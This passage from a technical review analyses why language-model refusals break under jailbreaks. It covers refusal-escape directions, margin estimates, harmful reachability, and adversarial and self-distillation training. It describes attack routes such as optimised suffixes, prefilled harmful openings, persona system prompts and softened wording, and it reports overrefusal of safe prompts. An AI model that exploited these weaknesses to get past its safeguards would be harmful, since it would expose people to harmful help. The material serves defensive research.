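The theory also assumes that there is a subspace U around each harmful prompt such that small changes to x affect the model's assessment of harm only through their component in U. A small step perpendicular to U therefore leaves that assessment unchanged, at least to first order (ignoring curvature).

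Now split the gradient into a part inside U and a part at right angles to it:

g = g_U + R.

The second part, R, is the refusal-escape direction. For a small harm-preserving step Δ, the product g_U·Δ is zero, so the answering score changes by

g·Δ = R·Δ.

If R is zero, small steps that preserve the model's reading of harm don't change the score to first order. If R is nonzero, a step along it moves the model towards answering without changing that reading.

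Suppose a prompt is represented by three numbers, where the first represents harm and the third represents a fictional setting. U is the first axis. If g = (−4, 0, 3), then more harm makes the model more likely to refuse, more fiction makes it more likely to answer, and R = (0, 0, 3). If the model is linear and the prompt's answering score is −6, the nearest boundary point is 6/5 = 1.2 away, but moving there reduces the harm coordinate by 0.96. Moving along the third axis reaches the boundary at a distance of 6/3 = 2 and leaves the harm coordinate unchanged.

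Making the score ten times less steep, with g = (−0.4, 0, 0.3), increases these distances to 12 and 20, but the harm-preserving route still exists. With g = (−4, 0, 0), the ordinary margin is only 1.5, yet R is zero and no harm-preserving step reaches the boundary. In this example, making the score depend only on harm protects the model better than a large margin does.

The original gradient (−4, 0, 3) also has no escape direction if U includes both the first and third axes, because a change of setting then counts as a change in harm. Whether an escape direction exists therefore depends on the choice of U.

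### Tracing the escape direction through the network

Chen and colleagues prove that R is exactly a sum of contributions from different parts of the network. Suppose the example has one layer with two outputs,

a = x₁ − x₃/4 and b = x₃,

and that the answering score is −4a + 2b plus a constant. Substituting gives −4x₁ + 3x₃, the same gradient as before.

Changing the harm coordinate x₁ affects only a, so the harm subspace at the output is the a-axis. The score's 2b term lies outside this subspace and contributes 2x₃ at the input. This is the terminal source, where something other than harm feeds directly into the final decision. The −4a term lies inside the subspace but expands to −4x₁ + x₃, so the fictional setting also weakens the harm signal in the layer. The x₃ in this expansion is called leakage. The two contributions, (0, 0, 2) and (0, 0, 1), add up to R = (0, 0, 3). If the score had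 −b instead of +2b, they would cancel and R would be zero, although both sources would still exist.

The general proof repeats this layer by layer. Let J_t be the derivative matrix of step t. The harm subspace moves forward through the network as U_{t+1} = J_t U_t, while the gradient moves backward as G_t = J_tᵀG_{t+1}. Split each G_t into a part A_t inside U_t and a part R_t at right angles to it. Then

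R_t = B_t + J_tᵀR_{t+1},

where the leakage B_t is the part of J_tᵀA_{t+1} at right angles to U_t. The other term needs no further splitting, because for any u in U_t,

(J_tᵀR_{t+1})·u = R_{t+1}·(J_t u) = 0.

If we apply the rule backward from the last step to the first, R becomes the sum of every layer's leakage and the terminal source, each carried back to the input. In a standard transformer, the leakage splits into contributions from attention, feed-forward layers, normalization (which rescales activations) and residual connections (which add each layer's input to its output).

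The formula holds exactly for any choice of U, but it does not determine how large the contributions are in a real model.

### The conditional trade-off

The argument for a trade-off between safety and usefulness relies on analytic functions, which locally equal their power series. Two analytic functions that agree throughout any small open region agree everywhere in a connected region that contains it. Chen and colleagues assume that the relevant parts of the model are analytic, so the contributions from normalization, residual connections and the terminal source are each either zero throughout the region or nonzero at almost every point. The attention and feed-forward layers have to cancel any nonzero contributions.

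Let E_h be the exact adjustment those layers must make around harmful prompts to keep R at zero, and E_b the adjustment they must make around harmless prompts to keep the model answering as intended. A model that matches E_h exactly throughout a harmful region must also match it on harmless prompts. So if E_h and E_b are different functions, no setting of the weights can satisfy both requirements.

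This result depends heavily on the word "exactly", as a one-variable example shows. An analytic function that equals 2x for every x between 1 and 2 must also equal 2x between 5 and 6, so it can't equal x + 1 there. But a polynomial can come as close as we like to 2x on the first interval and x + 1 on the second. The theorem therefore doesn't rule out a model that is almost free of escape directions and almost perfectly useful, though such a model might be hard to train. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that partial suppression may be enough in practice, and they don't prove that E_h and E_b differ in any real model. Requiring a single E_b is also a strong assumption, because there may be many ways to answer harmless prompts well.

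The analytic assumption is less of a problem. It fails for networks with abrupt switches, such as ReLU units, unless the theorem is limited to a region where no switch changes. Harmful and harmless prompts might then fall in different regions, and the theorem would not constrain how the model treats the two together.

The harm subspace is harder to justify. Nobody has shown that how a model recognizes harm depends on a well-defined subspace of its input, and the theory doesn't provide a way to find one. A 20-token prompt with 4,096 numbers per token has 81,920 coordinates. If U had ten dimensions and the gradient pointed in a random direction, only about 0.01% of its squared length would lie inside U. Trained gradients aren't random, but an R of exactly zero would still be extremely unlikely, so it is more useful to ask how large R is than whether it is zero.

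Even a large R may not help an attacker who can only enter text, because replacing a word may change the meaning and move the embeddings too far for the first-order approximation to hold. A refusal-escape direction is a weakness in the model's local geometry, and only a search over real text can show whether a jailbreak lies along it.

### What the experiments establish

Chen and colleagues tested five Qwen, Llama and Gemma models with 4 to 14 billion parameters against five automated attack methods. For each combination of model and attack, they collected 100 pairs of prompts, or 2,500 pairs in total. Each pair contained a harmful prompt that the model refused and a jailbreak version of it that succeeded. They inserted blank tokens to align the two prompts, then moved the embeddings in a straight line from one to the other.

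To calculate R, they needed a harm subspace, U. They assumed that a model's response to a plain harmful prompt depends mainly on harm, so they defined U as the line along the gradient g at that prompt. This definition makes R zero at the starting point. In the three-number example, it treats all of (−4, 0, 3) as the harm direction, including the part that reflects the fictional setting.

Inserting blank tokens made R much larger. But U has no component at the new positions, so any sensitivity there counts as escape. The finding confirms that text added around a request can affect refusal, which the successful jailbreaks had already shown.

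The second result has a similar problem. Along the path to the jailbreak, R accounted for nearly all of the local change in the answering score. Three of the five attacks keep the original request intact, so the path changes only the inserted positions. The path is therefore at right angles to U, and R must account for all of the change. The result is more informative for the two attacks that rewrite the request, though a single line like U would rarely account for much of any path in such a large space.

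Of the components, the terminal source contributed most consistently across models and attacks, which suggests that factors other than harm directly affect the decision to answer. This fits the 2023 idea of competing objectives. But the result also depends on the choice of U, because a one-dimensional harm subspace leaves out most directions in the final activations.

The paths don't depend on U. In many cases, the Qwen3 models stopped refusing within the first 5% of the path, while the Llama and Gemma models typically kept refusing until 20–60%. This may mean Qwen3's refusal boundary is closer in embedding space. However, the intermediate points don't correspond to real text, and the judge checked only whether the model had refused, not whether the output was harmful.

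A more convincing test would define U without using the refusal gradient. Chen and colleagues suggest defining it from contrasts between harmful and harmless prompts, and the matched pairs from the roleplay study would suit this well. Researchers could then measure what share of the refusal gradient lies outside U, compare successful jailbreaks with failed ones and with harmless rewrites, and check whether training that reduces R also reduces the attack success rate.

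## Measured margins around real prompts

Researchers can't check every rewording of a prompt, so they estimate the prompt's distance from the refusal boundary indirectly. They read the model's scores for individual tokens, ask it the same question many times, or test how its decision changes with wording and context. Such an estimate is a useful margin if a small value on a refused prompt means a jailbreak is likely to succeed.

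### Token scores as a margin

At step t of the response, the compliance–refusal margin in the May 2026 study *Beyond Attack Success Rate* is

S_t = μ_comply(t) − μ_refuse(t).

Each μ is the average of the ten highest logits (token scores before conversion to probabilities) from a fixed list of phrases. The compliance list has 21 phrases, such as "Certainly", and the refusal list has 26, such as "I must decline". A positive margin means the compliance average is higher. S₀ is the margin at the end of the prompt, before the model has written anything.

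The team tried three types of attack on four open models, with 60 harmful requests for each combination. The average margin over the first five tokens separated successful jailbreaks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.77. S₀ scored only 0.68, so some of the information appears only once the model starts writing. A simple check for refusal keywords scored 0.75, nearly as high as the five-token margin.

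These figures pool 12 combinations with very different success rates, so part of a score's AUROC can come from differences between combinations. When the team calculated the AUROC within each combination and averaged the results, the five-token margin scored 0.72 and the keyword check 0.70. For optimised suffixes against Qwen, the margin scored 0.55, barely better than chance.

S₀ was positive on average in all 12 combinations, including those where the attack almost always failed, so zero on this scale isn't the refusal boundary either. In Mistral, S₀ averaged 4.51 under a multi-turn attack that succeeded 5% of the time and 3.04 under a fictional-scenario attack that succeeded 80% of the time. Anyone using the margin therefore needs to calibrate it separately for each model and prompt format.

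The margin also responds to the format of an attack as well as to harm. The team tested a rule that replaces the response with a refusal unless the margin turns negative within five tokens. The rule cut attack success from 39.6% to 13.1% and never replaced the response to an ordinary harmless query, but it did so for 46.0% of harmless queries written in an attack's format.

### Why the first few tokens matter

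*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* found that safety training acts mostly on the start of a response, which is why the start is informative. The probability of a harmful answer is the probability of its first token times the probability of the rest given that token. Suppose both are 0.9 before safety training. If training cuts the first probability to 0.0001 and doesn't change the second, the probability of the whole answer falls from 0.81 to 0.00009. The model now looks safe, but anyone who gets it to produce that first token still has a 90% chance of getting the rest.

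Real models behave somewhat like this. The base version of Llama 2 7B gave harmful responses to 68.6% of 330 harmful instructions, but to only 2.1–16.4% when the experimenters started its response with a refusal phrase. The chat version gave no harmful responses when it wrote the whole response itself. Its harmful response rate rose to 42.1% when the experimenters supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, and to 57.0% when they supplied the first 40.

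The team then fine-tuned the chat model on 256 harmful requests. The training responses often began with up to 100 tokens of a harmful answer before switching to a refusal. This reduced the two rates to 2.8% and 4.5%. It also cut the success of optimised suffixes from 65.6% to 19.0% on one test set and from 36.5% to 18.4% on another, with little loss of general quality. This is stronger evidence than a correlation because the researchers changed how deep the training reached and attack success fell, though the extra safety examples may also have helped in other ways.

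Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) explain in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* why ordinary training mostly changes the start of a response. If a model already gives the correct next token probability p, the slope of the training loss with respect to that token's logit has size 1 − p, which is only 0.01 at p = 0.99. After "I cannot", even a base model can predict much of the remaining refusal, so training on the later tokens changes it less. But the later tokens they measured in two Llama models had probabilities nearer 0.5, where the slope is half its maximum. The effect is real but weaker than in their proof, which assumes probabilities close to 1.

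They also found that a short harmful passage placed deep inside a refusal could turn the rest of the response harmful. The model therefore has to be able to return to refusing from any point, and protecting more of the opening isn't enough. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) tested nine models with harmful openings of up to 2,500 tokens. Refusal collapsed as the openings grew longer, and earlier training meant to deepen it helped only near the start. But a classifier could detect the harm from the model's activations at every depth tested.

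Newer training methods affect tokens later in the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) reports that, between positions 20 and 100, its method suppressed unsafe tokens 2.7 times as strongly as standard preference training. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, found that the trained model differed greatly from the base model throughout the response on safety data but only slightly on general data.

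### What a single refusal hides

Because a chatbot's output is partly random, a refusal is only one of many possible responses to a prompt. Suppose a model starts its response with "I" 80% of the time and "Sure" 20% of the time, and 90% of the responses that start with "Sure" turn harmful. If we always take the most likely token, we see only refusals, but if we sample, the chance of a harmful response is 18%.

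In October 2026, Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, proposed measuring this chance, which they call harmful reachability:

H_L(x) = Σ p(y | x),

where the sum covers every L-token response y to prompt x that a judge model rates as harmful. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10⁴⁰ possible responses of just eight tokens, so they approximate the sum with a tree. At each step, they keep the most likely tokens until these cover 99% of the probability, but never more than two. After eight steps, the tree has at most 256 branches. The judge labels each branch, and the score is the total probability of the harmful ones.

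Keeping only the top two tokens at each step can leave out most of the probability. If those two cover 99% of the probability at every step, the tree keeps 0.99⁸, or about 92%, of the total. If they cover only 70%, it keeps about 6%. The score is therefore a lower bound on what the same judge would find in the full set. Eight tokens also cover little more than the opening of a response.

Kapoor and colleagues tested four models on 100 plainly worded harmful requests. None of the models gave a harmful answer when always choosing the most likely token, but their scores were 0.002 for Llama 3.1 8B, 0.004 for two Qwen 2.5 models and 0.211 for Mistral 7B. The researchers then put 30 of the requests into 18 jailbreak templates, drew 100 responses to each resulting prompt and had a different model judge them. The rank correlation between the score and the share of harmful responses ranged from 0.53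 to 0.73 across target models.

This is good evidence that the score predicts how often a particular jailbreak prompt will work. The comparison between models suggests that the score of a plain request may not predict how easily someone could jailbreak it. Mistral scored about fifty times as high as Qwen 2.5 7B on plain requests, but when the researchers took the highest-scoring template for each request, Qwen reached 0.907 and Mistral only 0.782.

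In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) instead sampled 10,000 full responses to each of 313 plainly worded harmful queries and judged them. Llama 3.1 8B answered 1.6% of the queries harmfully when it always took the most likely token, but it answered 74.0% of them harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries. For Olmo 3 7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

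To avoid drawing so many responses, they sample from a version of the model steered towards harmful answers. They then weight each response by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the steered one. If half of the steered model's responses are harmful, and each harmful response is 5,000 times less likely under the original, the estimated probability that the original gives a harmful response is 0.5/5,000, or 1 in 10,000.

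If we count every response other than a harmful answer as a refusal, a prompt with a 1-in-10,000 chance of a harmful answer is 9.2 units of log-odds from the boundary, and one with a 1-in-100 chance is 4.6 units away. Angell and colleagues found that ordinary rewrites, with no attempt to jailbreak the model, could change this probability by several factors of ten, each of which shifts the margin by about 2.3 units. A margin measured for one wording can therefore be badly wrong for another.

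Estimates for many queries are more useful together than individually. Angell and colleagues used them to predict the average and worst-case risk on queries they hadn't tested. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) looked at cases where the riskiest query had less than a 50% chance of getting a harmful answer in a small test, but more than a 50% chance in a larger set. Its forecasts of the larger set's maximum were off by 0.16, compared with 0.57 for reusing the small test's maximum.

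Repeated sampling also shows which requests lie near the boundary. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) collected 20 responses to each of 876 harmful prompts from four models, at several levels of randomness. Between 18% and 28% of the prompts, depending on the model, got a mixture of refusals, partial answers and full answers, though inconsistent judging caused some of this. For 89% of the copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 responses agreed, while none of the 15 self-harm requests was that unstable. People disagree about whether reproducing copyrighted text is harmful, so the instability of the copyright requests fits the label-noise theorem's prediction of poor robustness around borderline requests.

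### How rough the boundary is between paraphrases

Anonto, Al Nahiyan and Hassan (2025), in *How Semantically Stable Are LLM Refusals?*, looked for cases where a model answers one wording of a harmless request and refuses another. They took 2,000 prompts from three existing benchmarks and generated five variants of each by changing its words, its tone or the strength of its keywords. The resulting dataset, ParaGuard, has about 10,000 prompts grouped into paraphrase clusters.

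A variant had to pass three automatic checks. Its sentence embedding needed a cosine similarity of at least 0.60 with the original, no more than 90% of its characters could overlap, and a group of safety classifiers had to give it a risk score between 0.30 and 0.70. These checks are fairly loose. Two prompts with a similarity of 0.60 may ask for different things, and a mid-range risk score doesn't show that a prompt is harmless.

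For each refused prompt r, Anonto and colleagues find the five most similar prompts that the model accepted. They give each pair of an accepted prompt a and a refused prompt r a confusion score,

CS(a, r) = 0.4·D + 0.1·P + 0.5·Q.

D is the average distance between the embeddings of matching tokens, and P is the average difference in the probabilities the model assigns to those tokens. Q is the difference in the prompts' perplexity, rescaled to run from 0 to 1. Perplexity is higher when the model assigns lower probabilities to a prompt's tokens. A refused prompt's score is the average over its five pairs. Across all refused prompts, the Confusion Index is the mean score, the Confusion Rate is the share of scores that are at least 0.75, and the Confusion Depth is the standard deviation of the scores.

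| Model | Prompts refused | Confusion Index | Confusion Rate | Confusion Depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 13B | 62.2% | 0.749 | 50.13% | 0.028 |
| Llama 2 7B | 59.1% | 0.748 | 47.92% | 0.029 |
| o3 | 8.15% | 0.743 | 29.70% | 0.030 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 6.29% | 0.754 | 41.30% | 0.031 |
| Mistral Nemo | 4.81% | 0.715 | 20.70% | 0.040 |
| Qwen 3 8B | 4.66% | 0.670 | 0.40% | 0.034 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.65% | 0.737 | 40.88% | 0.038 |
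| gpt-4o-mini | 3.81% | 0.695 | 6.10% | 0.033 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 1.90% | 0.683 | 2.45% | 0.035 |

Llama 2 13B and gpt-3.5-turbo have almost the same Confusion Index, but Llama refused about ten times as many prompts. Mistral 7B and Qwen 3 8B refused equally often, yet their Confusion Rates were 40.88% and 0.40%. The gap between those rates exaggerates the difference between the two models, because most of the average index values are close to the 0.75 threshold, where small differences in the index produce large differences in the rate.

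The confusion score also rises as the accepted and refused prompts become more different, which is strange for a measure of contradiction. If a model refused one prompt and accepted a nearly identical one, the boundary would have to run between them, but the pair would score close to zero. The table is therefore better evidence that false refusals differ in kind than that one model's boundary is rougher than another's.

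Anonto and colleagues conclude that refusals of risky-looking paraphrases are more consistent than refusals of safe ones, but their breakdown gives this little support. Among paraphrases that kept the meaning but changed most of the wording, the Confusion Rate was 27.8% for high-risk prompts and 27.3% for low-risk ones, based on only about 18 and 11 refusals respectively.

*Which Words a Model Fears* (2026) gives more direct evidence of a rough boundary. Replacing one word in a wrongly refused prompt with a harmless synonym lowered the refusal rate by 3 to 28 percentage points across eight models. Replacing an unimportant word changed it by at most 2 points.

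Both studies use harmless prompts, so they measure the roughness of the boundary, not the risk of a jailbreak. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) ran a corresponding test on 647 harmful requests, each worded at three levels of bluntness. Gemma 4 31B answered 52.6% of the indirect versions, 11.0% of the intermediate ones and 1.9% of the blunt ones. It refused 344 of the requests when they were blunt but answered them in a softer form. For 86% of those 344, at least one answer was considered harmful by two separate graders when judged against the original request, so the softer wording had not just turned most of them into milder requests.

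### The same attack in a different context

Even when a prompt's wording is fixed, its distance to the boundary depends on what else the model has been told. *The Fragility of Jailbreak Robustness Across Operational States* (Park, Kim and colleagues, August 2026) kept each jailbreak prompt the same and changed only the system prompt. It used five personality descriptions, such as conscientious or agreeable, that had nothing to do with safety.

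One attack on Llama 2 7B succeeded on 2% of 50 harmful requests in the default state and on 58% when the model had the conscientious personality. A personality prompt cut another attack's success on Llama 3.1 8B from 54% to 2%. At least one personality raised the success rate in 18 of 21 combinations of model and attack. That count is somewhat inflated, because the best of five alternatives will often beat a single default by luck. But luck can't explain a rise from one request to 29. Without a jailbreak, the models gave no harmful answers in any of these contexts, so testing only plain requests would have missed the effect.

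No personality prompt was safe or unsafe in general. The conscientious prompt raised the attack success rate against Llama 2 7B by 56 points for one attack and 4 for another, but did not raise it for the third. Success also depended on the prompt's wording. When each personality prompt was paraphrased ten ways for Llama 2 13B, the five personalities still ranked in the same order by attack success, but their average success rates were 6 to 17 points higher than with the original wording.

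Park and colleagues could predict these outcomes from the model's activations just before it responded. A linear classifier separated successes from failures with an AUROC of about 0.97, and each context's average position along the classifier's direction correlated at 0.94 with its attack success rate. On ordinary role prompts shared by users, the same direction gave an AUROC of 0.89 and a correlation of 0.61. The 0.97 and 0.94 figures may be too optimistic, because the same 50 requests appeared in all six contexts, so the training and test data could share requests.

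Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, predict how vulnerable a whole model is to jailbreaks. They send it a few probe prompts, compare its responses with those of models they have already tested, and assume that models which respond alike are similarly vulnerable. They tried to identify the most vulnerable quarter of 79 models. With 50 probes instead of the full 2,622, their combined predictor scored 0.94 on a scale where 1 is perfect and guessing gives about 0.25.

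Most of that success came from counting how many of the 50 attacks worked, which made up 84% of the prediction on average. Similarity between models helped more when probes were scarce. With five probes, it scored 0.67, compared with 0.59 for counting. Harmless probes predicted susceptibility about as well as a typical category of harmful ones. Helm and colleagues also gave one Gemma model 100 different system prompts and found attack success rates from 22% to 80%, so even a model-level score should be reported with the context in which it was measured. Testers can use such a score to decide which systems to worry about, but not to find which prompts lie near those systems' boundaries.

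### What a valid margin for text would need

The best predictors here, the classifier on activations and harmful reachability, take the finished jailbreak prompt as input. This makes them useful for monitoring, but a margin should be computed from the plain request and predict how hard it would be to find a jailbreak.

Such a margin could be defined as follows. Let x be a harmful request, x′ any prompt that asks for the same harmful help, and q(x′, c) the probability of a harmful answer to x′ in context c. The margin is the smallest distance d(x, x′) at which

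q(x′, c) ≥ τ

for some context c that the developer allows. The threshold τ has to fall as the user gets more tries, and a value of about 0.69/n makes at least one harmful answer in n tries as likely as not.

Existing work covers parts of this definition. Angell and colleagues can estimate q for a given prompt, and Park and colleagues show why c has to vary. The graded rewordings of harmful requests come closest to holding the purpose fixed, but nobody has measured the distances between them. Choosing d is difficult. Counting edits treats substituting a synonym and adding the word "not" as equal changes, while embedding similarity can be high for prompts with different purposes.

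A successful jailbreak at distance d proves that the margin is at most d. Guaranteeing a minimum margin requires a proof that covers every allowed rewording, because a search that finds no jailbreak may have missed one.

Researchers would also have to show that the margin predicts attacks they didn't use to design it. They should test this within one model and one type of attack, and compare the margin with simpler alternatives such as a keyword check or a handful of trial attacks. Training that widens the margin should then make those attacks fail more often. Prediction alone isn't enough. Kwon found that adding back the single direction that best distinguished refusing from complying restored at most 7% of refusals during a strong attack.

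## Training methods that widen or smooth the boundary

If narrow margins or steep boundaries make refusal fragile, training that widens the margins or smooths the boundaries should make jailbreaks harder to find. Flattening the loss by itself made image classifiers more robust. Experiments on refusal usually change the training data, the loss and the geometry together, so they can show that a method works without showing whether the change in geometry is the reason.

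### Adversarial training

Adversarial training teaches a model to refuse the prompts that currently fool it. Let A(x) be the set of prompts an attacker can build from a harmful request x without changing its purpose. Let h(x, y) be 1 if a response y gives real help with x, and 0 otherwise. Akhondzadeh, Zargarbashi and Bojchevski (2026), in *Adversarial Self-Distillation*, write the goal as

min_θ E_x [ max_{x̃ ∈ A(x)} E_y h(x, y) ],

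where θ stands for the model's weights and y is a response that the model samples after reading x̃. The inner maximum is the attacker's best prompt, and the outer minimum is the training that defends against it. In geometric terms, training tries to push the refusal boundary outside A(x) for every harmful request. It widens the margin only in the directions that A(x) covers, so if A(x) contains only added suffixes, nothing in the objective protects against paraphrases.

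A model that refuses everything would minimize this objective perfectly. Developers therefore add a second term for ordinary requests, as Fu, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks*, do:

min_θ α·L_adv + (1 − α)·L_utility.

L_adv is low when the model gives a safe answer to a harmful request with an adversarial suffix attached, and L_utility is low when it gives the usual answer to a normal instruction. Akhondzadeh and colleagues ran one round of their own method on Llama 3 8B with and without a term similar to L_utility, then tested both models on XSTest, a set of safe prompts that look unsafe. The model trained with the term complied with 75.6% of them, and the model trained without it complied with none.

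Searching for adversarial text is slow, because the search has to try many combinations of tokens. Fu and colleagues needed between 9 and 20 hours to train each model. A faster method, continuous adversarial training, perturbs the prompt's embeddings instead, where the search can follow the slope of the loss. Fu and Wang (2026), in *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory*, write its objective as

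min_θ −α·E log [ p(ỹ | e(x) + δ*) / p(y | e(x) + δ*) ] − E log p(y′ | x′).

Here e(x) is the harmful prompt's sequence of embeddings, ỹ is a safe answer, y is a harmful one, and (x′, y′) is an ordinary instruction with its answer. The perturbation δ* moves each token's embedding by at most ε, in whatever way makes the harmful answer most likely. The goal is thus to guarantee a margin of ε per token in embedding space.

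Fu and Wang trained six models this way, in at most 17 minutes each. The success rate of optimized suffixes fell from 84.6% to 12.6% on Vicuna 7B and from 74.6% to 7.4% on Mistral 7B, but only from 41.0% to 23.6% on Llama 2 7B. The method also made the models much less helpful. Mistral's answers beat those of an older reference model 91% of the time before training and only 16% afterwards. Fu and Wang didn't measure overrefusal.

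It isn't obvious why small movements of embeddings should protect against changes of words. If every other token lay within ε of the original, resisting all perturbations would include resisting all substitutions. Otherwise the protection has to extend beyond the region that training covered. Fu and Wang studied a linear model of attention and proved that its error under attack is at most of order

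(1 + Mρ²/N²)·Σσᵢ⁴ / (σ_min⁴ + ε⁴),

plus a constant. The attacker changes M of the N examples in the prompt by up to ρ each, and the σ's are the singular values of the embedding matrix, which measure how much it stretches inputs in different directions. A larger ε lowers the bound. The largest σ is the embedding step's Lipschitz constant, so the bound also connects robustness to smoothness. However, it is only an upper limit, and it concerns a regression problem rather than refusal.

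They tested the idea by penalizing differences among the singular values during training. Vicuna's win rate rose from 37% to 65%, while the suffix success rate rose only from 12.6% to 16.4%. But on Llama 3.1 8B, the win rate fell from 46% to 30% with little change in robustness. The new version also reduced α from 0.5 to 0.1, and a fivefold change in penalty strength produced no clear trend, so the experiment doesn't establish that smoother embeddings caused the gains.

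Latent adversarial training applies the same min–max idea to activations inside the model. Other methods change how much each adversarial example counts. Zhang and Birrell (2026), in *Information Theoretic Adversarial Training of Large Language Models*, give examples with higher losses exponentially more weight. If two examples have losses of 1 and 3 and the reweighting parameter is 1, the second gets 88% of the weight. They report much lower attack success rates with little reduction in usefulness.

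### Why short suffixes can protect against long ones

Longer adversarial suffixes give an attacker more freedom, but training against them takes more compute. Fu and colleagues argue that training against suffixes of length on the order of √M is enough to defend against suffixes of length M.

Fu and colleagues' proof uses a single linear attention layer that solves regression problems. Each prompt contains N worked examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), where yᵢ = w·xᵢ for some hidden w, and the model must predict y for a new x. The examples correspond to tokens, and the attacker appends M more of them, shifting each added x by up to ε. The researchers couldn't solve the min–max problem exactly, so they minimized an upper bound on its loss.

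The solution is easiest to see when the d coordinates of each input are independent and have variance 1. Training multiplies the model's usual estimate by

c = 1/(Γ + ε²ψ), with ψ = d·M_train²/(N + M_train)²,

where Γ is close to 1 if N is much larger than d. Training against longer suffixes makes c smaller, so the prediction responds less to any change in the examples. In other words, adversarial training makes this model smoother.

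When ε is large and the suffixes are short compared with N, c shrinks in proportion to 1/M_train². The squared error that an attacker can cause grows in proportion to c²·M_test², which makes it proportional to

M_test² / M_train⁴ = (√M_test / M_train)⁴.

If the attacker's suffix becomes four times as long, doubling the training suffix cancels the effect.

This result describes how the error bound scales but doesn't show that the error is small. The full bound includes a constant equal to four times the error of a model that ignores its examples and always predicts zero. Such a model is immune to the attack but useless, like a chatbot that refuses everything. The theorem doesn't show that the trained model does any better.

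Fu and colleagues trained five chat models against suffixes of 5 to 50 tokens (M_train) and attacked them with suffixes of 5 to 120 tokens (M_test). When training and testing used the same attack, the attack success rate correlated with √M_test/M_train at above 0.7 in every model. Training on 20-token suffixes lowered the success rate of attacks with up to 120 tokens by at least 30% in every case.

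The correlation doesn't confirm the square root, since other ratios that rise with M_test and fall with M_train would also correlate with success. The correlation was weak or absent for several other suffix attacks, partly because training had already reduced their success to nearly zero.

Longer training suffixes did not help consistently against attacks that rewrite the whole request. An attack in which a second language model repeatedly revised the request succeeded against Vicuna 84% of the time before training, 42% after training on 20-token suffixes and 55% after training on 50-token ones. We would expect this if training mainly widens the margin in the directions it covers. The team varied the suffix length deliberately, so the experiments show that length matters. But the team didn't measure whether the language models became smoother, and they tested general helpfulness rather than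 overrefusal.

### Training a model to return to refusing

Adversarial training usually rewards one written refusal for each attacked prompt. Akhondzadeh and colleagues point out that this barely specifies what a model should do once it has started to comply. They tested a version of Qwen2.5 14B trained with distributional adversarial training, which uses generated prompts to make the attacks more varied. The model almost always refused when it wrote the whole response itself. When they supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant answer, it no longer refused directly, but mostly produced broken text and sometimes complied.

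Their alternative, adversarial self-distillation, uses two copies of the same model. The student receives the attacked prompt x̃ and writes a response. The teacher receives the original request x, which it normally refuses, and computes its own next-token probabilities at each position in the student's response. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's on responses that a judge classifies as harmful. This amounts to a local smoothness condition, since two prompts with the same purpose should produce nearly the same distribution of responses.

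Suppose the response has already begun with some text w. Let r be the probability that the model still ends up refusing, and let K be the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the student's and teacher's distributions over the rest of the response. Then

|r_student − r_teacher| ≤ √(K/2).

If K = 0.02 and the teacher returns to refusing 90% of the time, the student does so at least 80% of the time. The guarantee is useful only if the teacher is reliable, and the loss used in practice only approximates K.

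The table gives the share of 100 harmful requests for which at least one of several attacks succeeded, together with compliance on XSTest.

| Model and training | At least one attack succeeds | Safe prompts answered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 14B, original | 100% | 84.0% |
| Distributional adversarial training | 44% | 50.0% |
| Self-distillation | 14% | 31.2% |
| Llama 3 8B, original | 100% | 80.0% |
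| Distributional adversarial training | 47% | 42.4% |
| Latent adversarial training | 96% | 52.8% |
| Circuit breakers | 98% | 79.2% |
| Self-distillation | 8% | 44.0% |

On Qwen, self-distillation blocked more attacks than distributional training but also refused many more safe prompts, so part of the gain may come from refusing more broadly. On Llama, it blocked more attacks and refused slightly fewer safe prompts, which suggests a better-shaped boundary. But the Llama version also trained on 500 safe prompts that resembled harmful ones, and the test attacks were of the same types as the training attacks. Akhondzadeh and colleagues acknowledge that they need a full curve of robustness plotted against helpfulness to tell a better boundary from a more cautious one.

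Self-distillation also kept refusals varied. In 100,000 responses to harmful requests, the Qwen model with distributional training gave the same response 99.7% of the time, while the self-distilled model almost never repeated itself. If varied refusal openings spread refusal over more internal directions, this variety could contribute to the self-distilled model's robustness, but the team didn't test that.

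### Moving harmful and harmless representations apart

Circuit breakers, which Zou and colleagues introduced in 2024, act on the model's activations instead of teaching it a particular response. Training changes the activations that accompany harmful answers until they no longer resemble the originals. This makes it harder for the model to continue a harmful answer, whatever prompt led to it.

Lu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *X-Boundary*, found that circuit breakers and several other defenses also disturbed the activations for borderline safe requests, such as a question about the health effects of methamphetamine. Their method tries to separate the two groups before erasing the harmful one. Let R₀ be the original model's representation of a request and its answer, and R the representation in the model being trained. X-Boundary combines three losses, each averaged over its own training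 set:

- Separation: max(0, cos(R(refusal), R₀(borderline safe answer))).
- Erasure: max(0, cos(R(harmful answer), R₀(harmful answer))).
- Retention: ‖R(x) − R₀(x)‖ for ordinary answers, borderline safe answers and refusals.

The erasure loss, which comes from circuit breakers, reaches zero when a harmful answer's new representation is at right angles to its old one. The separation loss compares borderline answers with refusals, rather than with harmful answers, because Lu and colleagues expect erasure and retention together to turn most harmful representations into refusal-like ones. Separation and erasure get most of the weight early in training, which then shifts gradually to retention.

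Two very short vectors at right angles are still close together, so right angles alone don't guarantee a wide gap. The retention loss helps by keeping the lengths roughly fixed. Two vectors of length 10 with a cosine of 0.9 are about 4.5 apart, and turning them to right angles increases the distance to about 14.1. These distances are between groups of representations, not from a prompt to the refusal boundary.

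Lu and colleagues trained four chat models and attacked them with three kinds of multi-turn conversation. The table averages their results over the three attacks and over four overrefusal tests.

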